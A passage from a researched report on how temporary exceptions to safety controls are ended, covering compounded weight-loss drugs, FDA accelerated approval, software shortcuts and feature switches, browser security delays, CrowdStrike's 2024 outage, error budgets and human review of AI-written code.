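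Sellers relied on another part of the law, which says a compounded drug is not a copy if the prescriber decides that a change makes a significant difference for a particular patient. Some patients need an unusual dose, but companies could offer the same altered product to thousands of people. In *The Vitamin Alibi*, Pitts (2026), a critic who once worked at the FDA, complained that compounders were adding a vitamin and calling the result personalised medicine.

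The FDA was still trying to enforce the ban in late 2026. RAPS's *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations* reported that the agency had warned more than two dozen telehealth companies over their marketing of compounded weight-loss drugs. CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reported that in September the agency told a major compounding pharmacy it had broken the law by making copies in "inordinate amounts". In November, *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) still described compounded weight-loss drugs as a lucrative business for telehealth companies. The ban was at best partly restored, because it was back in force but companies were not fully complying with it.

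The shortage list tracks whether a manufacturer can supply enough of a drug, but many patients wanted copies because they could not afford the brand, and they still had that reason after the shortage ended. Defenders of compounding openly argue that it lowers prices and widens access. They are right that the approved drugs are expensive, but an exemption from safety review is a poor way to address high prices. FDA (2026) lists improper storage during shipping among its concerns, and the agency has received hundreds of reports of side effects and dosing errors. Those reports do not show whether copies are more dangerous than the brands, because nobody knows exactly how many people take the copies.

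### Why some exceptions lasted longer

| Exception | Time until the control returned | Who wanted to keep the exception | What users could turn to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine tests | About six weeks | Hardly anyone, once children were paralysed | Vaccine that had passed stricter tests |
| Antibody tests | Seven weeks, for a partial return | Companies selling unreviewed tests | Tests that the FDA had authorised |
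| Hand sanitiser | About 21 months | Few companies by the end | Ordinary sanitiser at ordinary prices |
| Weight-loss drugs | Two to three years in law; incomplete in practice | Telehealth companies, compounders and many patients | Approved drugs, often at a higher price |
| Examination before online prescribing | Not restored after more than six and a half years | Patients, doctors and telehealth companies | A visit in person, sometimes hours away |

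The two fastest restorations followed harm or failure that outsiders could see and measure. Paralysis appeared within weeks of an injection, and a laboratory could check an antibody test in days by running it on blood samples of known status. Misuse of a stimulant is much harder to trace to the lack of an in-person examination, because some patients would have misused the drug even after one.

Setting an end date did not reliably end an exception. The antibody policy had no fixed date and lasted seven weeks, while the prescribing exception was given several end dates and outlasted them all. The sanitiser policy also had no end date at first, and it ended when the FDA judged that the shortage was over. The legal basis for copying weight-loss drugs ended the same way. The two shortages ended so differently in practice mainly because people who stopped buying copied semaglutide paid more for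 the drug, while people who stopped buying distillery sanitiser lost nothing.

Whether an exception was extended probably depended more on what users would lose when it ended than on how well organised its beneficiaries were. Distillers, telehealth companies and compounders could all lobby, but only telehealth companies and compounders had customers who would suffer from the change. Five cases cannot settle this, especially since the exceptions with dependent users also had profitable sellers. If this is right, though, a regulator that wants to restore a control should start arranging an alternative for users while the exception is still running, as the DEA might have done by opening its special registration in 2020 instead of 2027.

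Evidence that an exception was safe had surprisingly little influence on whether it was extended. The DEA justified its extensions mostly by the disruption that ending the exceptions would cause, and it will not have prescribers' own data for years. The reassuring findings on buprenorphine could have supported an early permanent rule for that drug alone. The DEA issued a separate rule for buprenorphine in January 2025 but then delayed its start until the end of the year. Even after the rule took effect, doctors could keep using the general exception, which had fewer conditions.

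## When a drug is approved before its benefit is confirmed, is the missing trial done?

Since 1992, the FDA has let companies sell some drugs before showing that the drugs help patients, provided they show it afterwards. This route, called accelerated approval, postpones a safety control, whereas most of the pandemic exceptions suspended one. The control is restored only if the company runs the missing trial and somebody acts on the result.

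### How accelerated approval works

Accelerated approval was a response to AIDS. US law required companies to prove in rigorous trials that a drug worked, and people with AIDS were dying while they waited for the results. The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 and Congress wrote it into law in 1997, according to the agency's *Project Confirm*, which tracks cancer drugs approved this way.

A cancer trial would ideally measure how long patients live, but that can take years. Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts a surrogate measure, such as whether tumours shrink, if it is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". This pathway is for surrogates with weaker evidence than cholesterol, which predicts heart disease so reliably that the FDA grants regular approval to drugs that lower it (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*).

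In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial by an agreed date. The FDA converts the drug to regular approval if the trial verifies the benefit; otherwise, the company or the FDA can withdraw the approval. FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence* (2025) explains that the original rule also let the FDA withdraw approval if the company did not pursue the trial with due diligence.

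The cancer drug olaparib shows why the confirmatory trial matters. In 2014 the FDA approved it for some ovarian cancers because tumours had shrunk in a study of 137 patients, all of whom took the drug. But a drug that shrinks tumours can still shorten lives if its side effects are bad enough. According to *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review*, survival in the confirmatory trial of 266 patients was worse with olaparib than with chemotherapy. The maker then withdrew olaparib for that use.

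### Finished trials, proven benefits and final decisions

Companies eventually finish most of these trials. *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that favours the scheme, covers all 344 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2024, counting each use of a drug separately. The FDA had converted 189 of them (55%) to full approval, and 45 (13%) had ended in withdrawal. The other 110 were still undecided, but only 23 were more than five years old. An FDA official argued that just 6% of products remained on sale unconfirmed after a decade or more, according to Citeline's *US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation*. Some of those are antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, which nobody can test in patients unless there is an outbreak.

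Many trials finish late, though. The medical news site HCPLive described a study of 177 required trials, of which 100 had finished or fallen due by September 2021. Of those 100, 54 were late. Some companies never ran the trial, and the approval was withdrawn for that reason. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals (AAs)*, a consultancy's analysis of 37 withdrawals with recorded reasons, attributed 27% of them to the lack of a trial.

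A finished trial may still not show whether patients live longer or better. A 2024 study by Ian Liu and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA examined 46 cancer drug approvals granted from 2013 to 2017, each with at least five years of follow-up. The figures below come from *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a summary by the American Association for Cancer Research, and from Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024).

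| Outcome | Approvals (of 46) |
|---|---|
| Trial results were available | 39 |
| Trials showed longer survival or better quality of life | 20 |
| The FDA converted the approval | 29 |
| The approval ended in withdrawal | 10 |
| The trial was still running, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 |

The FDA must have converted at least nine approvals without a proven benefit, even if it converted all 20 that had one. The confirmatory trial often measured another surrogate. Maestro Database, which also covers later approvals, reports that 29 of 48 conversions relied on surrogates. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, a study of 38 drugs approved from 2012 to 2017, reports that the FDA also converted some approvals before companies had completed every required trial.

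A second surrogate result can still have value, since delayed tumour growth in a randomised trial is better evidence than tumour shrinkage in a study with no comparison group. Survival can also be hard to measure fairly, because doctors often switch patients in the comparison group to the new drug when they get worse, which can hide a real gain in survival. So the 19 approvals whose trials showed no such benefit may still have been useful. But the FDA had postponed the question of whether patients live longer or better, and that question is still unanswered for many of the drugs it converted to regular approval.

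Confirmatory trials that take longer also tend to have worse results. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that conversion to full approval took a median of 2.2 years when the confirmatory trial showed a survival benefit and 3.7 years when it did not.

### Why a late trial gets harder to run

Once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a trial in which they might not get it. Companies therefore often run the confirmatory trial on people at an earlier stage of the disease, which leaves some doubt about whether the drug helps the patients it was first approved for. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA data on cancer drugs, for which conversion to full approval took an average of three years when the trial had begun before accelerated approval and 4.9 years when it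 had not. Companies with promising drugs may also start their trials sooner, so the early start may not explain the whole difference.

Folotyn, a lymphoma drug, is an extreme case. The FDA approved it in 2009 with no confirmatory trial under way. Doctors began using it routinely, which made it harder to recruit patients for a trial, and the drug later changed owners. The confirmatory trial is now due to finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

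The company earns money from the drug while the trial is unfinished. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a federal estimate that Medicare and Medicaid, its counterpart for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs whose confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. A company that suspects its drug will fail the trial therefore has a strong reason not to hurry, though most delays may be innocent.

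### Makena

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women with a previous premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011, after a small study suggested that it made another premature birth less likely. A larger trial, reported in 2019, found no such benefit. Fortune (2023) reported that FDA staff saw no reason to keep the drug on sale, given that its possible side effects included blood clots and depression.

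In October 2020 the FDA's drug-review centre proposed withdrawing Makena. Its maker, Covis, contested the proposal and was entitled to a public hearing, which took place two years later. The advisers at the hearing voted 14–1 for removal, according to Medical Xpress (2023). The presiding officer wrote a report, and FDA gave both sides until 6 March 2023 to respond. On 6 April the agency's commissioner and chief scientist withdrew Makena and eight generic versions with immediate effect (FDA, 2023). This was 30 months after the proposal, and the drug had been on the market for 12 years.

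It was the first time the FDA had forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market entirely. In 2011, after an 11-month process, the agency had withdrawn its approval of Avastin for breast cancer against the maker's wishes, but Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers.

Delay keeps an unproven drug off the market before approval but on the market afterwards, so a company that expects to lose the argument can still gain by using every step of the procedure. The company may also have a sympathetic case. Covis (2023), for example, pointed out that Makena was the only approved treatment for its purpose.

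Unlike Covis, drugmakers usually withdraw voluntarily when the FDA asks, and they have contested only three proposed withdrawals. Even so, in a study of four cancer uses that were eventually withdrawn, withdrawal came between one and 47 months after the first report of a negative trial, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025). Some of this delay is deliberate, because the FDA may leave a drug on sale after a failed trial if patients have few other options and the trial's design might explain the failure.

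Patients and their families can also resist a drug's removal. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded that its maker stop shipping it. Parents campaigned to get it back, and the agency let treatment resume for patients who could still walk. The confirmatory trial had missed its main goal, but parents considered the improvements in some secondary measures meaningful.

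### The reform of December 2022

Congress changed the law in December 2022, after a dispute over the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm and a federal report that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials were behind schedule. The FDA may now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. It must set the trial's conditions by the time of approval, and companies must report progress every six months instead of every year. The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. But the FDA does not have to use most of these powers, as an expert quoted in NPR's *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* (2023) emphasised.

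The FDA used the first power in March 2024, when it refused to approve odronextamab, a cancer drug, because of the enrolment status of its confirmatory trials, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*. The company complained that nobody had defined "well underway". In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance in which it asked for a realistic completion date, evidence of progress and a trial that had begun enrolling, but allowed exceptions. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that fewer than 150 Americans have, although enrolment in the confirmatory trial was not due to begin until early 2026.

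FDA's *Ongoing* lists cancer approvals whose benefit is still unconfirmed. The first ten on its July 2026 list were granted since May 2025. For six of them, the FDA's requirement refers to a trial that was already running. That is a good sign, but nine of the ten have due dates between 2027 and 2031, so it is too early to know whether the trials will finish on time.

For older approvals, Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* found that 24 confirmatory requirements were overdue in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late, including one that was nearly five years late.

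Withdrawals have become faster, and the law is only part of the reason. Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, was the first contested case under the new procedure, and the FDA withdrew it seven months after proposing to. But the agency had begun its own review of unconfirmed cancer approvals in 2021. Six cancer approvals ended in withdrawal from 1999 to 2021, compared with 25 since. More recently the pace has slowed. Xpovio's loss of one use in April 2026 was the first such withdrawal since 2024, according to BioCentury's *FDA’s April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026). That September, the FDA withdrew one use of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca because a trial had failed to show longer survival (Attobrah, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, 2026).

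It is less clear that conversion to full approval has become faster. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time from accelerated to full approval for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 years for 2014–2024. But that average leaves out cases still open, so it is biased towards quick conversions. Liu's study, which followed every drug for at least five years, found that the time to conversion had risen from 1.6 to 3.6 years, while the time to withdrawal had fallen from 9.9 to 3.6 years.

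The reform could also matter less if the FDA grants regular approval on the same kind of evidence. In July 2026 Brian Shkabari and colleagues published a study of 385 cancer approvals from 2006 to 2025, which found that in recent years most approvals based on surrogates had been regular ones (summarised in Al-Faruque (2026), *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*). Regular approvals do not carry the same duty to run a confirmatory trial. The FDA can still order studies after a regular approval, but these run late as well. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, described Tavneos, an autoimmune drug that the FDA approved in 2021 on condition that its maker run a safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21. Meanwhile the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a possible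 or probable link to the drug.

### Annual renewal in the European Union

The EU's version, conditional marketing authorisation, lasts one year, and regulators renew it annually until the company supplies the missing evidence, according to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*. In principle this puts the burden on the company.

Regulators nearly always renew conditional authorisations. In a review of the scheme's first ten years, the European Medicines Agency counted 30 of them. Of these, 11 had become standard authorisations, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons. Regulators had revoked none. A later study, *Trends in orphan medicinal products approvals in the European Union between 2010–2022*, followed 192 medicines for rare diseases. By the end of 2023 only six had lost their authorisation, which was conditional in four cases.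 Companies gave commercial reasons for five of the six.

The sixth was olaratumab, a cancer drug that the agency recommended withdrawing after its confirmatory trial found no survival benefit. Later trials of ataluren, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, also failed to show that it worked, yet it stayed on sale much longer, at more than €200,000 a year per patient, according to *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence*. The European Commission refused to renew its authorisation in March 2025, more than ten years after first granting it. The yearly deadline forced regulators to keep reviewing ataluren, but they were still unwilling to withdraw a drug that patients' families wanted.

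Regulators also sometimes disagree about what a trial has shown. In 2023 the European agency backed wider use of Pepaxto, sold in Europe as Pepaxti, citing the same trial that had led the FDA to seek the drug's removal, BioWorld reported.

### The case for approving early

Patients also die while waiting for proof that a drug works. Accelerated approval brought early HIV drugs to people who would have died before the full trials ended, and it did the same with imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. The FDA estimates that the scheme has brought cancer drugs to patients a median of 3.1 years sooner.

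Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied 90 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. They estimated that 178,708 Medicare patients took the drugs during early access and, using survival figures from the trials, that these patients gained 76,164 years of life, or about five months each on average. Three approvals, for lung cancer and melanoma, accounted for 68% of the gain. More than half of the patients took a drug with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% took a drug for a use that was later withdrawn. Each year of life gained cost Medicare about $263,000.

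These gains are a strong argument for selling promising drugs early, but they don't justify leaving the trials unfinished. Nobody could tell in advance which three approvals would matter most, and a late trial mainly prolongs the use of drugs that don't work. It is harder to decide whether to hold back a promising drug until its trial has started. For a common cancer, a company can usually begin enrolling patients before it applies for approval. But Forzinity's maker had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher that it would receive only on approval, so strictly requiring the trial to start first might have left patients without the drug or the trial.

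## Are temporary exceptions in software development and release removed?

When the FDA approves a drug early, it records the trial that the company still has to complete. A programmer who takes a shortcut often leaves a similar record in the code, as a comment that begins with "TODO" or "FIXME". Researchers call these shortcuts self-admitted technical debt, because the programmer openly leaves work for later. Software teams record the date of every change to their code, so researchers can see when a programmer added the comment and when, if ever, someone removed it.

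Most of these shortcuts have little to do with safety. In *Wait For It*, Maipradit, Treude and colleagues (2019) sorted 286 of them by hand. They found that 44% marked a missing function, 17% marked code that needed reorganising, and 8% were explicitly temporary workarounds. The comments therefore show how well programmers keep promises to return to a piece of work, which is only indirect evidence about safety checks. It is also unclear how many shortcuts result from pressure. According to *Evidence is All We Need* (Chowdhury, Kidwai and Asaduzzaman, 2024), researchers who tested whether deadlines cause them found no evidence that they do, although researchers often assume so.

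### How many shortcuts disappear?

Estimates differ widely. *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues, 2017) examined five large open-source projects. Chowdhury's team later covered 49 open-source Java projects. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (Melin, Eisty and colleagues, 2026) studied nine scientific programs and also summarised the 2017 results.

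| Study | Share of comments that developers removed | Time until removal |
|---|---|---|
| Maldonado and colleagues | 40.5% to 90.6%, depending on the project | Project medians of 18 to 173 days |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Under 39% overall, but at least 80% in about a fifth of projects | At least 100 days for 60% of removals, over 1,000 days for 20% |
| Melin and colleagues | 37.8% on average; 15.0% to 58.6%, depending on the project | Project medians of 112 to 497 days |

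Five of the 49 Java projects contain more than half of all the methods with such comments (a method is a named block of code that does one job), so they dominate the overall figure. In about four-fifths of the projects, developers had removed at least 40% of the comments, a share close to the bottom of Maldonado's range. For a typical project, the two studies' results therefore differ much less than their overall figures do.

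Chowdhury and colleagues also tracked the comments differently. They point out that earlier researchers counted a comment as removed when they could no longer find the method or file that had contained it. That overstates how often developers remove comments, because the comments in a renamed file are counted as removed even if they are still there. Chowdhury's team used a tool that follows a method when developers rename or move it. But they seem to have started from methods that still existed in a recent copy of each project, so they would have missed any comment that disappeared along with its whole method and probably understated removal.

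The length of follow-up matters too. Chowdhury's team left out marked methods less than two years old, to give developers time to deal with them. Melin's team describes no such exclusion, so some of the comments it counted as unremoved may have been only weeks old, which is the censoring problem again. Its data cannot establish its conclusion that most shortcuts in scientific software persist indefinitely.

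Scientific programmers may still be slower than others to clean up. Across the nine programs, developers removed a smaller share of comments in programs with more code per contributor. Spack, with about 280 lines of code per contributor, had the highest removal rate, and VisIt, with about 67,000, had the lowest. This is consistent with people failing to end exceptions because they lack the capacity, but nine programs is a small sample, and programs with many contributors may differ in other ways.

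Shortcuts also disappear sooner in some parts of a program than in others. *FIXME* (Muse, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) studied 102 systems that rely on databases and found that shortcuts in the code that communicates with the database did not last as long as those elsewhere. Developers may give priority to code where mistakes do more harm, or they may edit that code more often.

These figures come largely from open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. *Further Investigation of the Survivability of Code Technical Debt Items* (Zabardast, Bennin and Gonzalez Huerta, 2020) compared 31 open-source systems with two commercial ones, using an automatic checker rather than comments to find problems. The companies removed problems faster. Problems that survived beyond a certain age tended to stay much longer, so a team that does not remove them early may never do so.

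### Fixed, deleted or forgotten

A comment admitting a shortcut can disappear without anyone fixing the shortcut. Zampetti and Di Penta (2018), in *Was self-admitted technical debt removal a real removal?*, found that between 20% and 50% of these comments were removed accidentally, when developers deleted a whole method or a larger unit of code. Developers mentioned the removal in their commit messages only 8% of the time.

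Maipradit and colleagues rechecked 335 randomly sampled removals from Maldonado's data. In 49 cases the comment either had not marked a shortcut or was still there in some form. Of the 286 genuine removals, 166 (58%) did not fix the problem. If the other 42% did, and that share is typical of all five of Maldonado's projects, developers fixed about 17% to 38% of the shortcuts they had marked.

The rest are not all broken promises, because when developers delete the code around a shortcut, the shortcut goes too, as with NASA's waivers for parts that no longer flew. Deleting only the comment is worse, because the shortcut remains and developers can no longer find it by searching for the comment. The sample included 43 comments asking for clarification, such as "TODO why zero?", and developers handled 33 of them by simply deleting the question.

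Some evidence links marked shortcuts to errors. By one of Chowdhury and colleagues' measures, developers later fixed a bug in 3.5% of the methods that had started with a marked shortcut, compared with 1.1% of those that never had one. However, 60% of the marked methods were longer than ten lines, compared with 20% of the others, and longer methods have more room for bugs. Earlier studies of whole files found no consistent link between marked shortcuts and errors.

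### Workarounds with an exit condition

Some programmers write down what has to happen before they can remove a workaround. One comment in Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, marks a workaround "to remove after HADOOP-11938", the number of an entry in the project's list of problems to solve. Maipradit's team named such cases "on-hold" debt. These cases are the nearest software equivalent of an exception with an exit condition, and outsiders can check whether the condition has been met.

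Maipradit, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt*, found 133 comments of this kind in ten open-source projects.

| What happened to the comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Developers removed it before the event | 54 |
| Developers removed it after the event | 30 |
| Developers removed it, and the event had still not happened | 9 |
| It was still in the code, and the event had not happened | 30 |
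| It was still in the code, although the event had happened | 10 |

In 40 of these cases, the comment was still in place when the event happened. Developers later removed 30 of those comments, but the other ten were still there when the researchers looked, even though their exit condition had been met. Developers apparently removed about half of the 30 on the day of the event and took more than a year to remove 13%. The same-day removals probably involved someone who solved the underlying problem and knew about the workaround. Developers who did not know about the workaround would have had no reason to look for it, because marking a problem as solved does not alert anyone to comments that mention it.

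The figure of ten leftover workarounds may be too high. Developers had already dealt with four by the time the researchers began following up. The researchers reported the other six to the Hadoop project and received answers about two. In one case, developers had already made the planned change, and only the comment was out of date. In the other, the work was still undone long after the event, and the developers thought it was large enough to need a separate discussion.

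More than half of the removed comments were deleted before the event they specified had happened. The researchers did not establish why. Some developers may have found a better solution, while others may have deleted the code for unrelated reasons, as often happens with ordinary shortcuts. So an exit condition does not guarantee that people will wait for it, though waiting would not always have been better.

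### Suppressed warnings

Many teams run automatic checkers that search code for likely errors before anyone uses it. A developer who disagrees with a warning can suppress it, usually by adding a special comment at that point in the code. The checker still checks all the code, but nobody sees that warning again.

Suppressing a warning is often reasonable. Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, examined samples of suppressions in Java projects and judged why developers had added them. Between 27% and 34%, depending on the method of suppression, hid real problems that developers had put off. Only 4% to 5% silenced false alarms. In most other cases, the checker had correctly recognised a pattern that did not matter there, for example in test code. There is no reason to remove such a suppression unless the code changes.

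When the code does change, developers often forget to remove the suppression. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, examined 1,873 suppressions in ten Python projects and found that 50.8% no longer suppressed anything. For example, a developer might suppress a warning about a badly chosen name, later correct the name, and leave the suppression behind. Every project had some of these leftovers, from 3 of 104 suppressions in one project to 136 of 138 in another. The developers of the project with only three had removed many old suppressions when they switched to a different checker.

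The number of suppressions generally grew as projects developed. Developers usually removed a suppression within months or left it for a long time, and in 2023 one project still had some suppressions from 2015. Large reductions often followed large code deletions. In one project, a single change deleted 199 files and cut the number of suppressions from 530 to 230.

A leftover suppression is harmless until someone introduces a new error in the code it covers. Hu and colleagues examined the history of 1,537 suppressions and found 59 that came to hide more warnings than before, at least 184 in total. Only six of the 59 had previously become useless. The danger is therefore real, but it was small in these projects, where many suppressions concerned naming and style. In a wider set of 46 Python projects, only 39 of 7,357 suppressions concerned security.

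A computer can easily find unneeded suppressions by checking whether each one still hides a warning. In *RFR*, a request for other developers to review a change, Cobbs (2025) proposed adding this check to the compiler, the software that translates Java code for computers to run. OpenJDK, the project that maintains Java, says the reason for the proposal is that an old suppression could hide new bugs. This approach would be hard to apply to most government exceptions, because no one can automatically test whether a waiver is still needed.

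### Feature switches

A feature switch lets developers turn part of a program on or off without releasing a new version. They can give a new feature to a few users first and switch it off if it fails. Once the feature works, they are supposed to delete the switch, because each switch adds combinations of settings to test. A switch is a temporary arrangement that developers have promised to end, although it does not relax a safety control and often helps to apply one.

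Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, tracked the switches in two large open-source programs. GitLab's developers removed 88% of the 3,442 switches they added over five years. The developers of Kubernetes, which manages software running across many computers, removed 74% of the 603 they added over eight and a half years. The Kubernetes figure is probably too high because on three occasions developers rewrote or reordered the lines that define the switches. If the totals include all of those edits, as seems likely, the true share is closer to 60%.

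Unlike most research on comments, this study used survival analysis to account for switches that were still in use. Half of GitLab's switches lasted at least 185 days, and half of those in Kubernetes lasted at least 734. But GitLab releases a new version every month and Kubernetes about once a quarter, so in both programs the typical switch lasted about six releases. Developers may remove old switches when they prepare a release. If so, a deadline tied to a future version might work better than a calendar date.

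Kubernetes developers do write such deadlines into the code. In one note, they wrote that a feature became standard in version 1.33 and that they should remove its switch in version 1.36. But the note is only a reminder, and nothing stops them from releasing version 1.36 with the switch still there.

Tërnava classed eight Kubernetes switches and 25 GitLab switches as effectively permanent because they had lasted longer than any switch developers had removed. One of the Kubernetes switches had been at the earliest stage of testing since 2019. The label is premature, since developers could still remove any of these switches. Developers in both projects removed most of the switches they added, yet the number of active switches had grown over the years, to 155 in Kubernetes and 403 in GitLab. Exceptions can therefore accumulate even when most are removed, if people keep creating new ones.

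### The browser delays of 2020

Companies that release software also postpone safety measures for all their users at once. In February 2020, Google's Chrome browser began enforcing stricter rules on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. Chrome would normally withhold a site's cookies from requests triggered by a different site, which makes it harder for a malicious page to act on a site where the visitor is logged in. But the change could break websites that had not prepared for it. On 3 April, Google suspended it so that banks, online grocers, health services and government sites would keep working during the pandemic.

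In 2018, browser makers had also agreed to drop support in early 2020 for two old versions of TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic. Some government sites still relied on the old versions, and the companies did not want to cut people off from public health information.

| Measure | Original date | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's cookie rules | February 2020 | From 14 July 2020, extended to all users from 11 August |
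| End of old encryption in Firefox | 10 March 2020, reversed later that month | 30 June 2020 |
| End of old encryption in Chrome | March 2020 | 14 July 2020 |
| End of old encryption in Microsoft's new Edge browser | First half of 2020 | July 2020 |
| End of old encryption in Microsoft's Internet Explorer | First half of 2020 | September 2022 |

Four of the five measures were back or in place within about four months, while the pandemic continued. Google announced in late May that the cookie rules would resume with a particular version of Chrome, giving website owners about six weeks' notice. The companies had already built both measures, so restoring them mostly meant changing a setting rather than rehiring inspectors or clearing a queue. Website owners who had not adapted also had no lasting reason to oppose the change, since modern encryption was widely available and relabelling a cookie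 was usually easy.

Internet Explorer took much longer. Microsoft first moved the date to September 2020, then to spring 2021 at the earliest, and did not turn off the old encryption by default until September 2022. Many of the browser's remaining users were organisations with old internal systems that were expensive to replace. Microsoft ended the exception within months in one browser but extended it for two years in another, which suggests that users' dependence on the old encryption mattered more than the company's attitude to security.

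The encryption rule was also restored less strictly than the table suggests. At first, Chrome and Firefox showed a warning page that let users continue to sites still using an old encryption version.

### CrowdStrike's exempt updates

Sometimes a company never applies a safety control to certain changes. CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which runs deep inside the Windows operating system. The company released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it also sent out frequent small files describing newly discovered methods of attack, and these went to all customers' computers at once, including those of customers who had chosen an older version.

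The exemption had a reasonable purpose, because an attack can spread within hours and a customer who waits days for a description of it may be unprotected. CrowdStrike also treated the files as data for the program to read, not as new code, and relied on an automatic validator to catch errors.

On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike's investigation found that the file used 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, it crashed Windows. The mismatch had existed since February, but earlier files had not required the program to read the 21st piece. An error in the validator let the file through.

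CrowdStrike's engineers relied partly on the success of those earlier files when they released this one. Those successes, like the shuttle's safe flights, were weaker evidence than they seemed, because none of the earlier files had tested the part that failed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed usually needed repair by hand. Staged release would have limited the damage, because the crashes began almost immediately. If engineers had stopped after a first stage containing 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. In September 2024 a CrowdStrike executive told a US congressional committee that the company now released these files in stages too and let customers decide how soon to receive them. It had also added checks, including one for the number of inputs.

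These changes ended an exemption that CrowdStrike had never called temporary. It had no expiry date or exit condition, and before the outage there was little visible harm to prompt anyone to reconsider it. Customers who choose to receive the files late now accept a different risk, because they may be attacked before they receive the file that describes the attack.

### Google's error budget

Google's engineers have described a way to decide in advance when a team must slow its releases and when it may speed them up again. The team sets a reliability target, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully. The 0.1% of requests that may fail is the error budget. While the team stays within its budget, it can release changes as often as it likes. Under a sample policy Google published, a team that has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks stops all releases except urgent repairs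 and security fixes until it is back within its target.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, or 28 million over four weeks. A 99.9% target allows 28,000 of them to fail. Normally 500 fail each day, or 14,000 in four weeks. Then a faulty release causes 20,000 extra failures in one day. The total rises to 34,000, which is over the limit, so releases stop.

If the team does nothing else, it has to wait 28 days until the bad day drops out of the four-week count. But if it uses the pause to cut ordinary failures from 500 to 200 a day, the total falls by 300 each day and reaches 28,000 after 20 days, so the team can release again eight days sooner. This gives people who want to release new features a reason to help make the service reliable.

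This arrangement differs from most of the exceptions described so far because the same measurement determines when the restriction starts and ends, so nobody has to argue that an emergency has ended. Managers can still weaken it by granting exemptions or lowering the target. If the target were 99.5%, the same service could fail 140,000 times in four weeks, and the freeze would end at once. The method's strength therefore depends on how strictly the rules limit who may change the target.

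An error budget also works only when failures are frequent enough to count, like slow or failed web requests, which occur every day. CrowdStrike's earlier files had caused no comparable crashes, so an error budget would have been mostly unused on the morning of the outage and would have given the company no warning.

### Reviewing code written by AI

Many companies require a second programmer to review every change before it goes into a product. AI tools put this control under pressure because they produce code faster than people can read it. In 2025 Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, reported that developers on teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more code changes, while the time spent on review rose by 91%. The comparison suggests that review had become a bottleneck, but it does not show that AI caused the whole difference.

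Some teams have responded by loosening the requirement for human review. In February 2026 OpenAI described an internal product for which AI had written all the code over five months. People could review changes but did not have to, and AI agents did almost all of the reviewing. The team argued that with so much code arriving, mistakes were easy to correct and waiting held up too much work, though it accepted that the same approach would be irresponsible where changes were few. This reasoning is sound for mistakes that users notice quickly and developers can undo, but weaker for a security flaw that nobody notices until an attacker uses it. OpenAI did not present the arrangement as temporary, so it made no promise to restore human review.

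Others have kept human review or tightened it. The Linux project, which maintains a widely used operating system, holds whoever submits AI-written code responsible for reviewing it and does not let an AI tool sign off on a change. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require senior engineers' approval for AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon disputed parts of the report and denied that AI-written code had caused the outages.

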